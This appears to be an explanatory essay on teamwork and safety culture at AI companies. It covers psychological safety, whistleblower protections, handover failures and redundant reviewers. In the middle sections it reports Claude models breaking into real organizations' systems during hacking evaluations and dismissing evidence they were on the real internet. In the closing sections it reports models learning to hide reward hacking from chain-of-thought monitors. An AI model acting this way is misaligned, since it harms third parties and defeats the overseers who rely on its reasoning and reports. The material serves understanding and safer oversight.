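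In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) tested the idea at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. She first observed meetings and interviewed staff, then wrote a survey that 427 members of 51 teams completed. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." They also reported how often their team sought feedback, discussed errors and looked for better ways of working, which she called learning behavior. Separately, 135 managers who received the teams' work rated its quality and the teams' learning.

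Members of the same team gave similar answers about safety, and teams differed from one another. Teams that felt safer reported more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning. For performance, the correlations were 0.72 with members' ratings and 0.47 with managers' ratings. People who like their team probably rate everything about it favorably, which would inflate the correlations based on members' ratings, but those based on managers' ratings were still substantial.

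Edmondson expected psychological safety to improve performance only by increasing learning behavior. Consistent with this, safety no longer predicted managers' performance ratings once she accounted for learning behavior, which still predicted them. She also found more safety in teams that had adequate resources and information, and in teams whose leaders coached them, although the coaching result narrowly missed statistical significance when she tested it together with resources and information. But she took all the survey measurements at about the same time, so performance may also affect safety, because teams that are doing well may become more relaxed about mistakes.

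### What later studies add

A 2017 meta-analysis in the journal Personnel Psychology combined the studies that followed. Across teams, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.50 with information sharing, 0.52 with learning behavior and 0.29 with task performance, after correction for imprecise measurement. The performance figure was based on 33 results covering 2,802 teams. Among individuals, the correlation with speaking up was 0.31. People who feel safe may still stay silent because they see no point in speaking, and some may speak up despite feeling unsafe.

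The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on people's opinions. Among individuals, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with subjective ratings of performance, but only 0.07 with objective measures. Published studies also found a much higher correlation (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19). Among teams, the results did not differ significantly by type of measure or by publication status. The correlation between psychological safety and good relations with the leader fell from 0.44 to 0.15 when different people rated the two.

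Among well-studied teams, software teams are the most similar to those that build AI models. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. Most linked psychological safety with productivity, software quality, innovation, satisfaction, communication and decision-making. Barriers to psychological safety included poor leadership, heavy workloads and the way companies were organized. A mapping study sorts research without calculating an average effect, so an AI company cannot use it to estimate how large the benefits would be. Manzoor and colleagues found many suggestions for improving psychological safety, but limited evidence that they work or that their effects last.

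### Whether a team can be too safe

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli argued in *The limits of psychological safety* (2023) that moderate psychological safety goes with better performance of a person's assigned duties, while high psychological safety goes with declining performance. Their five studies included 301 nurses, 474 employees of knowledge-based companies and the shops of a retail chain. They found that collective accountability could reduce the decline. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli gave the example of a nurse, who should follow the standard protocol for giving medicine rather than try something new.

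*The Limits of Psychological Safety* is a detailed rebuttal by Psych Safety, a group that works on the subject and has criticized the paper since 2023. In the three studies that report where the decline begins, it starts at or above the 97th percentile, among the 3 percent of people or units reporting the most safety, or about nine in a sample of 301. The paper reports no statistical test of the decline. Its other analysis should have shown a curve that rises and then falls, but for six of the seven outcomes the curve bent the opposite way. The critics do not claim to have ruled out harm at high levels of safety, and they consider the retail study the strongest of the five. In that study, greater safety went with worse service and lower productivity in shops with low accountability.

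Higgins and colleagues (2022) studied 545 New York City public schools over three years and found that schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet a federal performance target. The best results came from relatively low safety combined with high accountability. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations* points out that "low" meant 2.6 on a four-point scale, so staff at these schools were not frightened. Teachers also work mostly alone, and the target depended on test scores.

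These studies cast doubt on the idea that more psychological safety always helps, especially where nobody is accountable for the work. They provide much less evidence about catching faults in an AI system. Cappelli's nurse should follow the protocol, but a colleague who sees the nurse depart from it needs to feel able to say so. An AI company can insist on careful evaluations and still welcome a report that one of them went wrong.

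### Listened to and then ignored

Staff can also feel free to speak but find that it makes no difference. A quarter of Milliken's interviewees kept quiet because they expected nothing to change. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that an insincere request for opinions can silence people more effectively than open authoritarianism.

Burris et al. (2022) report a field study in which the relationship between speaking up and an employee's own performance depended on whether the listener was a boss or a peer, and on how competent the listener was. Their second field study traced how competent managers use their resources to turn ideas into action. A sympathetic colleague with no authority over a launch or a training run may be easy to talk to but unable to act on the concern.

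In the GPT-4o case, testers voiced a concern, and OpenAI weighed it but released the update anyway. That team might have scored high on a survey of psychological safety. To find out whether speaking up makes a difference, a company would also have to record who considered each concern, what they decided and whether the person who raised it heard back, since people who never hear back have little reason to try again.

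### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI once gave departing staff a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked them to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to reveal that the terms existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back such equity from anyone. Within days the company dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual.

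The terms applied to people who had left, but they could also affect those who stayed. Employees learn what is safe partly from what happens to others, and they have to guess why a colleague resigned if that person cannot explain it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid staff from criticizing them over risks, to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to protect staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many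 of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### Two resignations in 2026

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished voice (speaking up about a problem) from exit (leaving). An employee who expects speaking up to fail may leave instead, and then the team loses both the warning and the person most likely to notice the next problem.

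Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post partly reproduced in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply was a senior researcher's view, not a company statement, but it does not suggest a workplace where nobody dares to mention the danger. The harder question at Anthropic may be what happens after people agree about the danger.

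David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing problems guarantees periodic failures, and that moving from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). In that reply, OpenAI did not say whether staff can slow a launch, and Robinson's judgment of the culture is one person's account.

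Coxon and Robinson may have argued their case inside the company for years, so their resignations do not show that they had kept quiet. The resignations also do not show how many colleagues agreed with them but stayed, or how many had left without a public statement.

Coworkers may also be unsure why someone left. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) cites earlier reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and reports no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Even if the company had good grounds, staff who do not know them might conclude that safety researchers who speak up lose their jobs.

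### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

An online essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, argues that a company could take risks that almost everyone in it would reject if they knew the facts. It might hire people who sincerely believe the risk is small, and it might replace anyone who objects. An employee who expects a replacement to do the same work may see no use in objecting alone, even if most colleagues privately share the objection.

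People leaving can have a similar effect, even if nobody plans it. Imagine a company of 100 in which 30 are seriously worried about the product. Each year, 30 percent of the worried staff and 10 percent of the others leave, and one in ten of their replacements is worried. After three years, about 13 worried people remain. Nobody has changed their mind or been told to keep quiet, but someone with a concern now has far fewer allies.

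The essay's other main mechanism is compartmentalized information. If recognizing a danger requires three facts and a different team holds each one, every team can honestly believe the product is safe. This resembles a hidden profile, except that the people who hold the facts may never meet.

The essay offers these as possible mechanisms and does not measure how much each one matters. In the comments, an OpenAI employee with the username leogao called selective hiring "very real" and said that people who care deeply about extinction risk often become stressed and leave. Leogao thought most of them left because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and that dismissals over the issue were rare. Leogao also doubted that compartmentalization explained much, since teams in a large company fail to talk to each other by default, and getting them to talk is often not enough to change what they do.

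That account fits the July 2026 break-in at least as well as deliberate secrecy does. The leaders of incident response could have been unaware of the agents' message board without anyone hiding it from them.

Robinson wrote that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, but the company's growth could explain that even if few of his early colleagues had left. According to leogao, the staff had roughly doubled every year. At that rate, someone who joined three and a half years ago would be among the longest-serving 9 percent even if nobody had ever resigned. Finding out whether worried employees leave more often than unworried ones would require departure rates for both groups, which outsiders do not have.

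Another commenter objected that many employees knowingly accept the risk. They believe a more careless competitor would take over if their own company fell behind, so they stay to do some good. Silence and ignorance are not the problem for these people, and a better reporting channel would not change their decision to stay. The commenter also found it worrying that staff at so many AI companies believe their own employer is the more careful one.

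### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses the concerns in the 2024 letter. Its whistleblower rules cover frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for a disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

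The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Employees may take their information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include the press. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The updates are useful because employees can learn from them whether anyone acted.

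These rules may not cover a pretraining researcher with no responsibility for safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking. Nor do they cover most everyday doubts. A tester who finds a model's tone slightly off, or an engineer who suspects that a grader rewards the wrong answer, seldom has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe is coming. What they noticed may later turn out to be part of a serious incident, but nobody knows that at the time.

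Legal protection also addresses only some of the reasons people gave for staying silent. It can make retaliation costlier for the company, but it cannot stop colleagues from seeing someone as a complainer. An engineer who used a formal channel to question one test result might earn that reputation faster. An engineer who notices an odd evaluation result mainly needs a team lead who will spend two hours checking it and won't blame anyone if it turns out to be harmless.

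## Handovers and unshared assumptions

Sometimes two teams each believe that a system is in order without realizing that they understand it differently, so neither sees a problem to report. Suppose one team builds a test environment and another runs tests in it. The builders say that the network is closed, meaning that they have written a rule to close it and expect the testers to check that the rule works. The testers assume that somebody has already checked. Each team does its own job correctly, but nobody discovers that the rule does not work.

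"The network is closed" can mean that someone plans to close it, that someone has changed the settings, or that someone has tried to connect from inside and failed. Colleagues who work together every day usually know which one a person means. People on different teams or at different companies would have to ask, but they seldom do when they think they understand the sentence.

### Knowing the same things and knowing who knows

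A shared mental model is a common understanding among team members of the task, the equipment and who does what. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. In 1993, they and Sharolyn Converse attributed this to team members' compatible understandings of their equipment, task, teammates and way of working together.

Transactive memory, which Daniel Wegner described in 1987, is a team's knowledge of which member knows what. It lets people specialize. An evaluator needs to know which engineer understands firewalls, but does not need to understand them personally. In the example above, the testers were wrong about both the equipment and who had checked it.

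Researchers often measure a shared mental model by listing concepts from a team's work and asking each member how closely every pair is related. Software turns each person's answers into a network and calculates how much the networks overlap. Researchers can also compare the networks with an expert's to see how accurate they are. Team members can have similar but inaccurate models, for example if they all believe that an open computer network is closed. Researchers mostly measure transactive memory with questionnaires about whether members have specialized knowledge, trust one another's expertise and coordinate well.

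*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of both concepts, covering 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. Teams with better shared or distributed knowledge performed better, with a correlation of 0.38 after correction for imprecise measurement. As in the research on information sharing, the correlation was lower for objective measures of performance (0.31) than for people's ratings (0.44).

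| Kind of knowledge | Correlation with teamwork behavior | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or accurate mental models | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The 0.62 correlation is probably too high, because many transactive memory questionnaires ask how well the team coordinates, which is itself a teamwork behavior. The correlation was 0.55 in studies that measured only whether members specialized and 0.68 in studies that used the broader questionnaires.

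The meta-analysis also tested whether knowledge helps to predict a team's performance beyond what its behavior and cohesion predict. Behavior and cohesion together explained 11.6 percent of the differences in performance between teams, and adding knowledge raised this to 18.4 percent.

The evidence is less certain about which kind of knowledge matters more. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the analysis with newer studies and found that transactive memory still had the stronger relationship with teamwork behavior, but shared mental models now had the stronger one with performance. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that a team's knowledge matters most when its composition, leadership, structure and technology do little to support performance. Two companies that work together through documents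 and occasional calls may be in that position, although these studies looked mainly at knowledge within a single team.

### Anthropic's open test network

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

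Anthropic told the models in their instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither company knew about the faulty configuration.

Anthropic does not explain what the misunderstanding was. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted internet access for some exercises, or each company may have expected the other to close the connection. Irregular told Axios only that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's collaboration and transparency, so the public record contains only Anthropic's account of what it believed about the network, without Irregular's understanding of what it had agreed to provide. Axios also corrected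 its article to say that, according to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped." Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, they already had an open connection.

While looking for the flag, the models broke into real organizations' systems and took credentials and data. Another assumption contributed to one of the incidents, in which Irregular had given a fictional target company the same name as a real website. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could search.

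### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. On July 23, staff started reviewing transcripts, the records of what the models had done. They found signs of internet access that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, and on July 27 they notified Irregular and the affected organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

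The review covered 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Someone who read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed them. But they could have discovered the fault without finding a break-in, by trying to open an outside website from one of the affected machines.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August, while preparing transcripts for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found another from January. An AI agent had done the July search and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic therefore began its investigation without knowing all the environments that were open to the internet, and the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months.

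Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have caught the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the evaluations, watching the logs during them or reading more of the transcripts and network logs afterwards. That spring, Anthropic had carried out a large security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. For most evaluations, staff ran automated reviews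 on only a sample of transcripts, and only afterwards.

### What testing partners must now verify

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- By default, the environment has no internet access and connects only to the service that runs the model. Someone verifies this before every evaluation.
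- Before the runs begin, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot complete a task often looks for another way.
- Every prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- An automatic monitor that has this list watches each run. If the model goes beyond the limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

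Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear instruction even if someone misconfigures the network. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model would start with the same mistaken assumption as the staff.

### From an operational explanation to a mixed one

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The models had seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By the end of August the company was describing both an operational security failure and alignment failures, and it set out the alignment failures in a longer assessment.

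In that assessment, Anthropic described two problems in the models: biased reasoning, in which they dismissed or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with the evidence changed. One model, Claude Mythos 5, did not meaningfully change its behavior when it was given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

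Even after the revision, the two companies' teams still bear some responsibility. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. A better-behaved model might have stopped in time, but the staff would still have been wrong about the network.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two groups assumed, without checking, that the interface between them worked. On the way to Mars, the orbiter occasionally fired its thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground reported the size of each push to the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, and the navigators assumed they were getting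 them, but the software reported pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter arrived about 170 kilometers lower than planned and was lost.

Unlike the two sides in the invented example at the start, these groups had written down what they meant, but nobody had properly tested the software against the specification. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had not helped test the ground software. In April, within about a week of starting to use the files, they saw that something was wrong, but they tried to resolve it by email instead of through the formal reporting process.

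The teams also had a gap in transactive memory. The spacecraft itself calculated the effect of each thruster firing in the right units and sent the result to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. If they had known whom to ask about the thrusters, they might have compared the two sets of figures and found the mistake.

### How I-PASS works

Hospitals have a similar problem every day, when one doctor's shift ends and another doctor takes over the patients. I-PASS is a method for this handover, and its letters stand for five parts. AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes them as follows:

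- Illness severity: the outgoing doctor classes the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher," who needs closer attention.
- Patient summary: this covers what brought the patient to the hospital, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan.
- Action list: each task has a deadline and an owner.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: the outgoing doctor explains what is going on, what might happen and what to do if it does.
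- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor summarizes what they have heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

Hearing first that a patient is unstable helps the incoming doctor judge which later details matter. In the synthesis at the end, the incoming doctor restates what they heard, so the outgoing doctor can notice a misunderstanding and correct it. In an ordinary handover, the listener may just nod at something they have misunderstood.

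### The nine-hospital study

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS in children's units at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then recorded errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first recording. The hospitals started at three different times. The comparison covered 10,740 admissions.

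The mnemonic was only a small part of the program. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, attended a two-hour workshop and practiced handovers in a simulation. Senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals built the format into their written documents.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
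| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Handovers also contained more of the important information, yet they took about the same time, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospitals that went without I-PASS over the same period. Other changes between the two periods, such as better staffing or another safety campaign, could have contributed to the result. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the same seasons and having hospitals start the program at different times. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which also supports their case, since healthier patients or less thorough record-keeping would probably have reduced that too. Another weakness is that the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the program had started, although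 the two doctors who classified each case did not.

Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers had improved at all nine. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, about twice the rate of the next highest, and both improved greatly. Errors at the other seven together fell by only about 13 percent, as calculated from the published counts. Medication errors, the largest category, did not fall significantly. Because the hospitals introduced everything at once, the study cannot show how much the I-PASS format contributed by itself.

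Later research supports the effect on handovers more clearly than the effect on patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 handovers in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* and found that most of the improvement in quality lasted for 18 months, but outcomes such as hospital readmission did not change significantly. The method also depends on staff continuing to use it, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls its most evident limitation. That paper cites a study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent.

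### Closed-loop communication

The receiver's synthesis in I-PASS is an extended form of closed-loop communication, which *Teamwork in multi-person systems* traces to 1995 work by McIntyre and Salas. One person sends a message, the other repeats it back, and the sender closes the loop by confirming or correcting what they hear.

Replying "understood" does not reveal an unshared assumption. Suppose a builder says that the network is closed, and a tester replies, "So you have tried to connect from every machine, and I don't need to." The builder can then explain that they have only changed the settings. If the tester had just repeated "the network is closed", the assumption would have stayed hidden. This is one reason for a receiver to summarize the message in their own words and ask questions, as well as repeat it.

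Closed-loop communication checks whether a message arrived, but not whether it is true. If Lockheed Martin, the orbiter's contractor, had told the navigators that the file was in metric units, they could have repeated this back correctly and still lost the spacecraft. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the network was open, so a careful conversation might have ended with both sides agreeing that it was closed. The conversation would have helped only if it had led someone to test the network.

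### An I-PASS handover for an evaluation environment

The table below illustrates a handover in which an outside partner gives a hacking exercise to an AI company, whose evaluators will run an unreleased model on it. The table does not describe a procedure that Anthropic or Irregular uses.

| Part of I-PASS | What the partner and the company might record |
|---|---|
| Severity | High risk: the model has no safeguards against hacking. Nobody starts a run until the network test is complete. |
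| Summary | The exercise has 12 machines and one fictional target. The network should connect only to the model's service. On Tuesday an engineer added a server for software packages, and nobody has tested the network since. |
| Action list | By noon, the partner's network engineer tries to reach the internet from all 12 machines and sends the results. By 2 p.m., the company's lead evaluator confirms that the exercise has a solution and that the target's name does not belong to a real organization. |
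| Situation awareness and contingencies | The new package server is the likeliest way out. If a machine contacts an outside address, the monitor stops the run and alerts the on-call staff at both companies. Either company can keep it stopped. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The lead evaluator explains what the partner has tested, what it has only configured, which tasks remain and whom to call about the network. |

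The entry about Tuesday's change is probably the most useful. A description of the intended environment would have left out the new server, so the evaluators would have had no reason to ask for another test. Recording what people have tested separately from what they have configured makes it harder to mistake a plan for a result. The names in the action list add to transactive memory, because the evaluators learn who understands the network before they need that person urgently.

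A form like this takes time to fill in, and the hospital study does not show that it would be worth the time here. Doctors hand over patients to other doctors with similar training many times a week. An evaluator and a network engineer at another company share less knowledge and may do a handover only a few times a year. They would get less practice with the form, but they may also need a clear handover more for the same reasons.

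The record also goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the environment. If an engineer opens a connection on Wednesday to install an update, a handover that was accurate on Tuesday will mislead everyone who relies on it. The evaluators would need to hear about the change and repeat the network test before the next run.

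## Checks that nobody owns

An evaluator will repeat a network test after every change only if someone has assigned them that task. Many checks in a company aren't assigned to anyone. Several people could do these checks and would agree that they matter, but each has other work and some reason to think a colleague is doing them.

### Watching a colleague's work

Mutual performance monitoring means that team members keep track of each other's work to catch errors and help. In *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) listed it as one of five core components of teamwork, along with backup behavior, in which a member coaches a struggling colleague, helps with the task or takes it over. They proposed that monitoring improves a team's results only through backup. For example, if an engineer notices a mistake in a colleague's grader but does nothing about it, the grader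 is still wrong.

They also argued that members need a shared understanding of each other's jobs to recognize errors, and enough trust that nobody takes a check as an insult. Their paper is a review that offers propositions for others to test.

In *Backing Up Behaviors in Teams*, Porter, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2003) had 71 teams play a computer simulation in which each member was responsible for part of a territory. Members helped a colleague more when that colleague's area contained far more work than the others'. Teams therefore give help at least partly according to need, at least when everyone can see who is overloaded. In an AI company, an engineer with too many training tasks to check may look no busier than anyone else.

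Help also has drawbacks. In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) observed 68 teams and found that members who gave a lot of help neglected their own tasks, while those who received a lot did less of their own work in a later task. Both effects were stronger when the workload was evenly spread and help was therefore less necessary. If a reviewer quietly repairs every faulty grader, the people who write the graders may start submitting worse ones. Returning a faulty grader with an explanation takes longer at first, but leaves its author responsible for it.

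### Leaving it to someone else

Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports the classic experiment on why people fail to act when others could. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed they were the only listener, and others believed that one or four more people could hear.

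| Other listeners the student believed were present | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one listener would go, if all were real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

The last column is a calculation from the published percentages that assumes each listener decides independently. On those figures, five listeners would have protected the victim no better than one, because each additional person made the others less likely to act, which almost exactly cancelled the benefit of having more listeners.

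Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. The students could not see one another, so they were not taking cues from calm faces nearby. Those who stayed put were not indifferent either. When the experimenter came in, many were visibly upset and asked whether the victim was all right.

The first experiment involved strangers who heard a seizure, which is very different from colleagues seeing a suspicious line in a training log. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a smaller effect than the first experiment suggests. The effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers, which is encouraging for colleagues. It was also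 weaker in dangerous emergencies, but an odd score in a training run seldom looks like an emergency. These studies don't show whether groups of AI agents behave in the same way.

A related problem, social loafing, arises after people have started work: they tend to put less effort into a joint task than into one done alone. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found an average effect size of 0.44, meaning a typical person working alone tried harder than about 67 percent of people working in a group. Most of the tasks were brief laboratory exercises such as shouting, clapping or listing ideas.

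The exceptions they found are more useful to a manager than the average. Loafing largely disappeared when others could evaluate each person's contribution. It was also weaker when people cared about the task or had something unique to contribute. People loafed more when they expected their coworkers to do well. A second reviewer with an excellent reputation could therefore make the first one less careful.

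Trust can have a similar effect. Langfred (2004) surveyed 71 self-managing teams of MBA students for *Too Much of a Good Thing?* and found that members who trusted each other more monitored each other less. Less monitoring was associated with poor performance in teams whose members also had a lot of freedom to decide how to do their own part. Low monitoring or high autonomy alone is fairly harmless, because colleagues who work side by side will notice some mistakes without looking for them, and colleagues who work apart can check each other's work. Researchers at AI companies often trust their colleagues and have a lot of freedom, but nobody has repeated Langfred's study there. The causation may also run the other way, since student teams that were doing badly for other reasons may have changed how they worked together.

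### When two reviewers are worse than one

Suppose one reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. A second, equally careful reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would miss 20 percent of the faults the first one missed. Together they would miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 50 percent. The pair misses 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5), which is worse than the single reviewer's 20 percent and takes twice the work. The pair matches the single reviewer when each catches about 55 percent, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 20 percent. If each slips only from 80 to 70 percent, the pair still does better than the single reviewer, missing 9 percent.

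The calculation also assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If 15 of every 100 faults are of a kind that neither reviewer knows to look for, each can still catch 80 of the 100 by finding nearly all of the rest. But together they will miss at least 15, even if neither relaxes. A third reviewer with the same training would hardly change that number.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about proposals to protect nuclear sites with more guards, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three ways extra safeguards can make a system less safe. People may shirk because they count on the other safeguards. An added component can bring a new danger that defeats the rest, for example if a new guard is working for the attackers. And an organization that feels better protected may take bigger risks, which cancels the benefit.

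The third of these would be hard to spot in an AI company. If a team learns that an automated scan will run after training, it may feel comfortable starting the run with less preparation. Sagan's point was that the value of another safeguard depends on how it changes the behavior of the people around it, as well as on its own reliability. He did not conclude that organizations should rely on single safeguards.

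### Why graders should not read a model's reasoning

Between them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported several cases of the same mistake. During reinforcement learning, the software or model that scored an attempt could also read the chain of thought of the model being trained.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It writes in its reasoning that it could edit the tests instead, and then does so. A grader that reads this reasoning will give a low score. The model can score higher in future by repairing the program properly, or by editing the tests without mentioning it. If the grader has trouble recognizing the trick from the finished work alone, training strengthens both responses, and editing the tests silently may be much easier to learn. Staff who later search the reasoning for signs of cheating will find fewer of them, whether or not the model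 cheats less.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and taught the model to hide its intent.

The companies differ in how much they depend on readable reasoning. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. So far, its monitoring has relied partly on the models' chains of thought. The ability to monitor models may also be shrinking even without any mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining lets models reason more without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. The researchers expect models' chains of thought to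 become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent, though they describe both of their measures as imperfect.

### Google's measurement

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the most direct measurement of the damage. It analyzes a training run in which the scoring put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

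The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less.

The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its hacks would have missed at least those shares of them.

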